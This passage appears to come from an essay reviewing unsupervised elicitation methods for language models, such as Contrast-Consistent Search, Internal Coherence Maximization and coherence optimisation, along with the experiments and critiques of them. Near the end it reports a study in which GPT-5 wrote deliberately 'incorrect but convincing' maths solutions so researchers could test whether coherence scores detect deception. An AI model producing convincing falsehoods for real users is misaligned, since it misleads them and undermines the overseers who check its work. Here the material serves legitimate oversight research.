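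Yudkowsky is right that people can't avoid using their reasoning to examine their reasoning, and that this alone doesn't discredit the result. The examination can even be useful, because reasoning sometimes fails it. His example is religious people who notice, while still believers, that their prayers aren't answered. But a coherent learner's high estimate of its own accuracy is no evidence that it is reliable, because Otto rates his own accuracy just as highly. The essay gives no rule for telling good loops from bad ones and leaves this to common sense, but Otto's common sense would get it wrong.

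Some initial doubt about his own prior would have helped Otto. He gave ten white balls in a row a probability of about one in 40 million, while Lena gave it 1/11. If he had started with even a one-in-a-million chance that Lena's prior was the right one, he would have favoured it by 3.6 to 1 after seeing the ten balls.

He could also change his mind in a way his prior didn't provide for. Richard Jeffrey, who called his view radical probabilism, pointed out that people often change their credences without learning any statement for certain. Someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight may go from 30 to 70 percent confident that it is green without being able to say exactly what they saw. Abram Demski has defended a version of this view that draws on logical induction, where prices change because the market has had longer to compute. On this view, a rational learner needn't follow a plan laid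 down at the start. But if she expects her credence to move in a particular direction, she should move it now.

Radical probabilism would allow Dawid's forecaster to recalibrate after seeing that temperatures had exceeded 80 of her 100 guesses. It would also allow Otto to reform but wouldn't require him to, since he doesn't expect his credences to move in any particular direction either. Dawid had already noted that abandoning one's prior doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

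A trader who bought a share in "white" from Otto before each of the first ten draws would have paid $2.02 in total and collected $10, and could keep winning for as long as the balls were white. Otto would therefore fail the test for a logical inductor if he never changed how he set his prices. But the test disregards losses on any finite number of days, so he could lose money every day for a thousand years and still pass if he then corrected his prices.

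## Labelling data by internal consistency in language models

Otto was wrong about nine balls in a row even though his probabilities obeyed all the axioms. Researchers have nevertheless used the axioms to look for true statements inside language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to find the right answer to a question even when the model's own output is false, for example because the model is repeating a common misconception.

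CCS uses a model's activations, which are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes a text. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers run the model on it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations. They subtract the average activations for each answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves make less difference. A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, then converts the activations into probabilities. Let p⁺ be the probability that "Yes" is right and p⁻ the probability that "No" is right. A computer adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

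(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1, as the axioms require. The second rewards confidence. Without it, a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would have a perfect score.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
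| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one probe implies that cats are mammals and the other that they aren't. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p never changes the first term, and it doesn't change the second if p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1. The lowest possible loss is 0 either way. The reversed probe is just as easy to build, because it has the same weights with opposite signs. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but someone still has to determine which group is true.

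Burns and colleagues compared both possibilities with the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy. They also suggested a method that doesn't need the answers. If "cats are mammals" and "cats are fish" fall into different groups, then "cats are mammals and cats are fish" must be false, so its group is the false one. But if we swap true and false throughout, "and" behaves like "or". The method therefore works only because we already know that "and" doesn't mean "or", and that missing information comes from our knowledge of English.

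Using the better of the two directions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' direct answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed above 80 percent on the same model. This is good evidence that activations can contain information missing from a model's answers. It is weaker evidence about lying, because putting correct answers before the questions had much the same effect.

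### A swap for every question

The ambiguity goes far beyond one reversed direction. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a first term of (h − h)² = 0. Its second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. Its loss is therefore as low as that of a probe that answers every question correctly.

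Their second theorem applies to any probe, using a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the loss. The loss is calculated separately for each question and then totalled, so swapping the two probabilities on any of the questions doesn't change the total. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and for each set some probe has exactly the same loss as the original.

These theorems show that a low loss is no reason by itself to think that a probe has found the truth. They don't show that CCS will find a useless feature in practice, because a probe as simple as the one Burns and colleagues used can't represent most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers. The probe that CCS finds depends on the wording of the prompt, the training procedure and whatever stands out most in the activations.

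Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where the task was to say whether each review was positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The accuracy of CCS and two similar methods then fell to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, they inserted the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. (They may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

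A third experiment avoids that alternative explanation. Farquhar and colleagues wrote examples in which Alice classifies texts by topic and is always right, except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. When they showed the model new texts about companies without stating Alice's view, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The two similar methods mostly gave the correct answer.

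Farquhar and colleagues predicted that more sophisticated consistency methods would have the same problem. Such methods might ignore the word "Banana", but a model that predicts text written by many kinds of people will probably represent what different groups believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This is a testable version of the alternative systems objection.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

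Wen and colleagues tried to overcome the problem by requiring more than logical consistency. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels with a high value of

U = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

To calculate mutual predictability, they take each label in turn, show the model all the other items with their labels, and record the log probability the model gives that label. They then add up these log probabilities. α sets the relative weight of the two parts. They start it at 50 and sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

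Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. It picks another item, or one that already has a label. Items that are logically related to labelled ones have priority.
3. It gives this item whichever label the model finds more probable after the other labelled items.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keeps the pair with the highest score.
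5. It keeps the changes if they raise the score. If they lower it by d, it keeps them with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some changes that lower the score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. With α at 50, a change that lowers mutual predictability by 0.1 and creates no inconsistencies reduces the score by 5. At the start T is 10, so the algorithm keeps this change with probability 0.61. By the thousandth step T is about 1.3, and the probability is 0.02.

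The random starting labels do little harm because the algorithm can revisit them later. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to recognise the task and did only slightly better than chance.

ICM also has a way to tell true from false that CCS lacks. Each item ends with the words "I think this claim is", followed by "True" or "False", and a pretrained model has seen these words used in a lot of text. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse. The other two compare writing correct code with cheating on its tests, again in both orders. The table adds made-up probabilities to their example. For simplicity, each of the four labels in a row has the same probability given the other three.

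| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label | α × mutual predictability | Inconsistencies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| All four claims are true | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.)

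The first two rows have opposite labels but are equally consistent, so CCS could not distinguish between them. The first scores higher here only because the model more readily labels honesty as harmless.

### The same label for everything

The third row of the table shows a weakness in the score. When every item so far is labelled "True", a model trained to continue patterns will give "True" a very high probability for the next one. Identical labels are therefore highly predictable but uninformative, and with the probabilities in the table, they score higher than the sensible labels even after the penalty for inconsistencies. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in practice, so they added the repair in step 4.

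Wen and colleagues give the algorithm rules for what counts as a contradiction, rather than having it discover them. One rule is that response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. Without this rule, the search for labels on a set of paired responses almost always gave every example the same label. On another task, this rarely happened even without any rules.

The rules are simple, and people could write similar ones for many tasks without knowing the answers, but they still come from outside the model. The rule that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right is also insufficient, because labelling every answer false would satisfy it.

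### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on true-or-false claims from several collections. For GSM8K, the task was to judge proposed solutions to school maths problems. TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Alpaca contains pairs of responses to users' requests, and the claims were about which response was more helpful and harmless. The researchers used ICM to label between 2,000 and 2,600 items from each collection, fine-tuned (further trained) pretrained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on those labels, and tested them on other items. For comparison, they trained the same models on the collections' own correct answers, called "golden" labels, or on labels from human annotators.

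For a fourth task, they used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels used for comparison | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) | |

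Five human annotators averaged only 60 percent on a sample of 100 pairs from the author's gender task, far below ICM's accuracy. This task is the best case for the method, because human supervision would have held the model back. On Alpaca, some of ICM's advantage may come from noise in the human training labels, since only one annotator labelled each training item, while the test answers were the majority view of four.

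Wen and colleagues also checked whether any labels of similar accuracy would have done as well. They randomly changed labels until the set matched ICM's accuracy, and this set was clearly less useful to the model. ICM's errors, unlike random ones, probably follow from whatever concept the model is using.

The models already had information about arithmetic and bloggers from pretraining. Some of the test questions may even have been in the pretraining text, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether they were for Llama. They think this overlap is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models did little better than chance when asked directly.

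The researchers' own test with poems shows ICM failing when the model lacks the relevant concept. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The labels could have been perfectly coherent around some other idea of a good poem, but nothing in the model or the poems indicated that the researchers preferred poems that mention the sun.

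### An assistant trained without human labels

The largest experiment used Anthropic's model Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on these labels to make a reward model, which scores responses. They then used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. They trained a second assistant the same way, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels.

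The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. But another reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, evaluated them, so the results don't necessarily show which assistant people would find more useful.

The reward models themselves differed more clearly. On average, the one trained on ICM's labels was less accurate than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult sets of comparisons, its accuracy was close to chance, while the model trained on human labels reached 66 percent. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels had slightly outperformed the same number of human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn things from good outside labels that it can't supply itself, especially in subjects like mathematics.

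In the forum post announcing ICM, Wen and colleagues wrote that the method still needs human input, such as a written description of the desired behaviour. A reader who had tried to replicate the results commented that much of the success seemed to come from the consistency rules and from words like "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts.

### How much the search adds

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested parts of the algorithm separately. They measured how much each part closed the performance gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples. A few examples with *random* labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap, depending on the task. The labels contained no information about the answers, but the examples showed the model what kind of question it had to answer.

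They then asked the model to label some items, used its answers as examples for the next round, and imposed the consistency rules each time. This closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap without calculating mutual predictability. They call this "bootstrapping", but "repeated prompting" is a clearer name because the procedure differs from Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge. Repeated prompting may favour mutually predictable labels indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. Still, the results suggest that much of ICM's success doesn't depend on its elaborate search.

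Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. To check consistency, the algorithm grouped the answers to each question by their *correct* labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all labelled "false" in TruthfulQA, so the algorithm had to give all four the same label. If the model easily identified one of them as wrong, this rule could lead the algorithm to label the other three "false" as well.

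ICM therefore received information about the truth on this task, though not the labels themselves. That information probably explains only part of the result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on TruthfulQA.

Attempts to repeat the other experiments have had mixed results. One of the original researchers reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code. But when Shrivastava and colleagues, who had confirmed their settings with the original researchers, ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the algorithm had labelled 256 items. When the task was to identify an author's gender, accuracy reached about 65 percent and then fell to 60. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct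 answers.

The near-equality with golden labels also depends on the amount of data. With about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000, golden labels improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods improved it less or not at all, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at this size because it was too slow. Their explanation for the difference is that a small amount of training mostly brings out what a model can already do, while a large amount teaches it something new. If so, the first experiments compared coherence with correct labels under conditions where correct labels had the least to add.

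### Moral judgments and national opinions

Other researchers have since used ICM on different material, which tests how widely it works but doesn't repeat the original experiments. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. ICM's labels matched those of human annotators at least 81 percent of the time with every model on about 2,000 everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

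The results varied much more on a second collection, which divides moral questions by type. With Mistral, a small model, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67 percent for direct answers to 96 percent for ICM. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it rose only from 49 to 60 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that weighing outcomes is harder for current models. Accuracy here means agreement with annotators, so a model with high accuracy can reproduce common moral opinions.

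Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how particular groups answer survey questions. They used it to label some questions with the answers that, say, people in Jordan would give, then gave the labelled questions to a chat model as examples before asking it about other questions. On a survey covering 13 countries, the chat model was 71.7 percent accurate with ICM's labels and 71.2 percent accurate with the real survey answers. On a survey of American political groups, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent.

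They also repeated the comparison with labels that were equally accurate but less coherent. Accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points on both surveys. On the international survey, the less coherent examples were no more useful than no examples. Coherence therefore matters here beyond the number of correct labels, presumably because coherent examples make it easier for the model to identify which set of opinions to continue. But the same effect could make coherent errors more harmful than scattered ones.

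The method worked badly for Nigeria, perhaps because the model's training text contained too little about opinions there. Mahbub and colleagues then added real survey answers for the four questions where ICM's confidence was lowest, and ran the search again with these answers fixed. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than thirty points, even though the new set of labels had a lower coherence score. The smallest of six models performed worse with examples from ICM than with no examples on three out of four datasets.

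These experiments suggest that the method can pick out a concept a model has already learned and apply it more consistently than the model does when asked directly. This works well when the concept is the one the researchers want, but they can't determine from a high score whether it is.

### Features that stand out more than truth

The usual test datasets make this problem easy to miss. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these datasets often have no feature more noticeable to the model than truth, contain similar numbers of true and false items, and include only questions with definite answers. Real tasks may lack all these advantages, so they built datasets without them.

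The researchers tested CCS, several other probes and repeated prompting. They used repeated prompting instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it produced labels of similar accuracy at much lower cost. This is a reasonable substitute, but ICM itself could do somewhat better or worse. They also included "easy-to-hard" methods, which train a probe on a simple task with known answers in the hope that it works on a harder one.

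In one experiment, the model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. The researchers added a sentence attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than two. This suggests that the more salient a feature is to the model, the more likely these methods are to label answers by that feature instead of by truth.

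Another experiment used political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether the statements were left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. The same was true of nearly every method, including repeated prompting, when they asked whether the statements were *factually correct*. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes.

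In a similar test, the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit. Most methods' answers matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for explicitness, or better. This time, only repeated prompting matched the explicitness labels clearly better. So the task description can steer these methods towards the right concept, but not reliably.

The political statements show how a coherent set of labels could mislead its users. A model might label the statements by party rather than by accuracy, with few contradictions and high confidence. Without independent labels for accuracy, nobody could detect the mistake from the results. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent. They are most likely to go unnoticed on tasks that people can't check, which are the tasks these methods are meant for.

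### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

People who look for rare problems usually have many harmless examples and few harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a malicious program. They measured success by AUROC, here the probability that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

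When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models and 0.67 with the smaller. The imbalance didn't affect that probe, because it had learned from separate labelled examples.

The effect was less regular on maths problems. As the researchers expected, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. To their surprise, it did about as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were wrong. So the proportion of true items doesn't by itself predict how well a method will work.

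To test questions without definite answers, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this by the share of variance in all the scores that came from differences among the maths solutions, weighting the two kinds of item equally. That share is 50 percent if the method treats opinions just like maths, and close to 100 percent if the opinions' scores cluster in the middle.

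Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method got less than 60 percent, including some that were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. If maths solutions and opinions have the same average score, 60 percent means that the opinions' scores vary two thirds as much as the maths scores. Repeated prompting gave confident verdicts on opinions that were neither correct nor incorrect. CCS failed differently, by separating the opinions from the maths. That may be partly because the mixture was artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge.

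They tried two remedies. One combines many probes, in the hope that some of them track the truth even if the most prominent feature is something else. On the political statements, combinations of probes tracked factual accuracy better than the other methods did. The other remedy trains a probe on both the CCS loss and an easy task with correct labels, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. The easy task should exclude some irrelevant features, and the CCS loss should help the probe adapt to the harder task.

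Both remedies sometimes improved the results, but neither worked reliably on all the datasets. The second also no longer relies on consistency alone, because it uses correct labels from outside. Even the purely unsupervised probes in these tests had some outside help, because Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues before them, used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

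## Coherence as probability under a pretrained model

The experiments on language models show that labels chosen for how well they fit together are often accurate, but not why. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that ICM, debate between models and some similar methods all favour answers that are jointly probable under a pretrained model, and that any gain in accuracy comes from what the model learned in training. In the abstract of their January preprint, they called these methods special cases of a single procedure and said it was optimal. They make narrower claims on both points in the body of the revised paper.

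### From fit to bits

Take a list of questions and a set of answers, one for each question. To measure the set's coherence, we put the questions in any order and add up the log probabilities that the model gives to each answer after seeing the earlier ones:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) = P(a₁ and a₂), and the same holds for longer lists. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum reduces to

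χ = log₂ P(a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ)

Coherence in this sense, χ, is the logarithm of the joint probability of a set of answers, and −χ is the set's description length in bits. The most coherent set is therefore the most probable and the shortest to describe. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, a pretrained model gives probabilities that people can compute.

For a Bayesian learner, the order of the questions does not affect the total. Language models only approximate this, because their predictions depend somewhat on the order of the examples in a prompt. Qiu and colleagues accept this as a first approximation. They also define a version for fine-tuning, in which the model trains on each answer before predicting the next.

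### Two sauces and two priors

Their example has two questions: which sauce a person puts on burgers (mayonnaise, mustard or another) and which sauce they dip fries in (mayonnaise, ketchup or another). The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and 0.175 to each of the four pairs of answers without mayonnaise. It assigns almost no probability to pairs with mayonnaise on only one food.

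Mayonnaise on both foods is the most coherent pair, even though mayonnaise is not the most probable choice for either one. Its probability is 0.3 for each food, compared with 0.35 for mustard on burgers and 0.35 for ketchup on fries.

Now suppose that the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to mayonnaise on both and 0.225 to each of the other four pairs. The table compares the two priors and includes mutual predictability, the score used in ICM.

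| Prior | Pair | Joint probability | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mayonnaise on both | 0.300 | −1.74 | 0 |
| Original | Mustard and ketchup | 0.175 | −2.51 | −2 |
| Changed | Mayonnaise on both | 0.100 | −3.32 | 0 |
| Changed | Mustard and ketchup | 0.225 | −2.15 | −2 |

With the changed prior, mayonnaise on both becomes the least coherent of the five pairs. The questions are the same, and each answer predicts its partner exactly as well as before. Only the probability that the model assigns to each pair has changed, so choosing the most coherent answers means choosing those with the highest prior probability.

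Qiu and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because users can make the same calculation favour truth, readability or good behaviour by choosing a different prior. A model that predicts what people find easy to understand would favour readable answers, and a model trained to behave well would favour good behaviour.

The example also shows that the most coherent answers can be less accurate than others, even when the original prior is exactly right about a population. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the expected share of right answers. Guessing mayonnaise for both foods is the most coherent choice and has the best chance of getting both answers right, but it would get only 30 percent of people's answers right on average, while guessing mustard and ketchup would get 35 percent.

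### Searching by resampling

A long list of questions has far too many possible sets of answers to compare them all. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that changes one answer at a time:

1. Start with any set of answers.
2. Pick a question at random and remove its answer.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their answers, and draw a new answer from the probabilities it gives.
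4. Go back to step 2.

In the long run, this process spends time on each set of answers in proportion to 2^(βχ). The user chooses β and applies it in step 3 by raising the probabilities to the power β and rescaling them. With β = 1 and the original prior, the sampler spends 30 percent of its time on mayonnaise for both foods, which is that pair's probability. With β = 5, it spends 79 percent of its time there under the original prior and 0.4 percent under the changed prior.

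The proof assumes that the sampler can get from any set of answers to any other by changing one answer at a time. If pairs with mayonnaise on only one food had a probability of 0, a sampler that started with mustard and ketchup would never reach mayonnaise. If each of those pairs had a probability of 0.001, the sampler would have about a 1 in 350 chance of switching to mayonnaise each time it redrew the burger answer. It would get there eventually, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this could take.

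Debate fits this scheme if we treat "Why is this claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" as two questions. Each side samples a new argument given the other side's last one, so debate is Gibbs sampling with two questions as long as the sides take turns. In the paper's pseudocode, both sides reply at once. This isn't equivalent, because two messages from the same round then belong to separate exchanges. In the sauce example, simultaneous replies would eventually pair mayonnaise on burgers with ketchup on fries about 10 percent of the time, although the model gives that pair a probability near zero. A larger problem is that a coherent pair of arguments doesn't settle which side is right. In most versions of debate a judge decides that, but the theory doesn't include a judge.

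In the method Qiu and colleagues call simple bootstrap, the model answers the questions in a single pass, seeing its own earlier answers as it goes. With β = 1, this draws each set of answers with exactly its joint probability, so it reproduces the prior and does not search for the most coherent set. When β is near 1, the error is at most proportional to |β − 1|, if the model's predictions stabilize as the list grows. The repeated prompting that Shrivastava and colleagues tested replaces old answers in each round, which makes it more like Gibbs sampling.

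Mutual predictability differs from coherence because each answer's probability depends on all the others, including later ones. The difference matters a lot when there are only two questions. Answering mayonnaise to both gets the best possible mutual predictability under either prior, because each answer makes the other certain. It would get the same score even if the pair's probability were one in a million. An outlandish theory whose parts imply one another could score just as well. The two measures are usually closer on long lists, because a model that has seen enough examples changes its predictions little when it sees more.

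Mutual predictability also takes a lot of computation, because it must be calculated separately for every item. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 items with ICM. In their revised conclusion, Qiu and colleagues call debate an exact instance of coherence optimisation, but they call bootstrap and ICM only "close relatives".

### What the theorems guarantee

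Suppose that someone draws N questions at random and looks up the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N labelled ones| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

The bound is tighter for more coherent sets. Few sets have short descriptions, so it is less likely that any of them matches the labelled sample by luck. But N counts only labelled examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing if N is 0, however many unlabelled questions a learner has.

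Even with labels, the bound is often too loose to use. Suppose a model labels a thousand statements and gives the labels a geometric mean probability of 0.9, each conditional on the earlier ones. The labels take 152 bits to describe. With 50 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.76, which is useless because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 15,500 labelled examples, far more than there are statements.

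The bound is loose because it covers every set of answers at once, so it holds even if people choose the answers after seeing the labels. If they fix the answers first, as in ICM, and then check 50 at random, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.19, regardless of how coherent the answers are.

The optimality theorem is about a method that uses labels. The method chooses the set of answers that maximises accuracy on the labelled examples minus a regularisation penalty, which grows with description length. According to the theorem, the description lengths should be determined by the prior with the lowest KL divergence from the distribution that the correct answers come from. KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available.

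This prior maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. The proof requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length, so for a description length of 152 bits the guarantee concerns outcomes with a probability far below one in 10⁴⁵. If log₂(1/δ) were 1,520, the lower bound would be below zero with fewer than 3,040 labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the theorem's limits in the revised paper. A method can have the best lower bound and still perform worse than others on typical problems, and they have not compared theirs with other kinds of regularisation.

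A low KL divergence doesn't ensure a good choice either. Suppose a population has the changed sauce preferences, but the model has the original prior. The divergence is only 0.17 bits per person. But the model's most coherent pair, mayonnaise on both, would get 10 percent of people's answers right, while mustard and ketchup would get 45 percent.

ICM and Gibbs sampling don't include a term for accuracy on labelled examples. To explain why they can work anyway, Qiu and colleagues use the chain rule again. Let "old" be the examples the model trained on and "new" its answers to the unlabelled questions:

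log P(new | old) + log P(old) = log P(new) + log P(old | new)

The old examples are fixed, so log P(old) doesn't change. The most probable new answers after training are therefore the ones that maximize the sum on the right, which is higher when the answers are simple and make the training examples probable. The training examples can thus partly substitute for labels.

This identity is exact for a learner that obeys the chain rule. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable number of unlabelled questions, maximising coherence alone gives the same result as the method with labels. Their argument relies on two approximations they don't prove, one of which is that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors. They say that none of their other results depends on the conjecture, but it is the only link between their guarantees and the label-free methods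 they set out to explain.

A different theory does offer a guarantee without labels. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a framework in which a model is coherent if it gives the answers to a question the same probabilities when the question is paraphrased. Moving to the nearest coherent model always brings it closer to the truth, provided the truth is coherent. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.5 for the other. With squared distances, the nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.7. This cuts the error from 0.26 to 0.18 if the answer is yes, and from 1.06 to 0.98 if it is no. As in Joyce's argument for obeying the axioms of probability, the gain is certain but the same size either way, and a model that favored the wrong answer before will still favor it.

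### The experiments

Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. In the main one, a Llama model with one billion parameters answered 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept a random quarter of its answers as examples and had the model answer the other problems again. They repeated the experiment with 100 random samples of problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent, although nobody told the model which answers were correct. When they kept 85 percent of the answers in each round, accuracy rose only to 27.7 percent.

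Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 percent, but picking that round requires knowing the correct answers. The researchers also had to draw half of the new answers from the model's original distribution. Without this, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of answers that were coherent but performed badly.

In a further experiment, they tested the model on 200 problems not used in the process. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to between 38 and 40 percent, which is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new questions. The size of the gain is less certain. Final accuracy on the problems used in the process was 40 to 45 percent in this experiment but 28 to 36 percent in the main one, although the paper describes the setup as the same.

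Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4 percent accuracy on GSM8K under different test conditions, so the process may have brought out an ability the model already had. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the premise that self-improvement can't create information that isn't already in the model. Some of the gain may even have come from seeing examples of any kind, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels helped considerably on similar tasks.

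Another experiment tested whether coherence can be used to detect deception. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, as well as solutions meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it evaluated each solution separately. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers took the log of each group's joint probability and subtracted the log probabilities of the separate solutions.

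The result is striking because the weak model probably couldn't follow the mathematics. But the score is the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio, extended to more than two items, and it can rank things differently from coherence as the paper defines it. With the changed sauce prior, mayonnaise on both has a ratio of 10, while mustard and ketchup have a ratio of 1.1 but a higher joint probability. The subtraction also penalizes solutions that are individually probable, as the deceptive ones were, which may explain part of the difference.

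Qiu and colleagues suggest that a liar has to avoid related truths, so the lie fits badly with other answers. They also claim that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful, but this is too strong. A deceiver who used the same false theorem in all five solutions might make each one very predictable from the others. They acknowledge that they tested only lies written on request.

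They also compared pretrained models, chat models and models trained to reason as priors. For each kind, they measured how well the coherence of eight other models' answers to research questions matched those models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. As the priors got larger, the trend was most favourable for pretrained models, followed by reasoning models and then chat models. This fits the theory, in which priors close to the data are better. However, eight models is a very small sample, and voters' preferences are a poor measure of whether answers are true.

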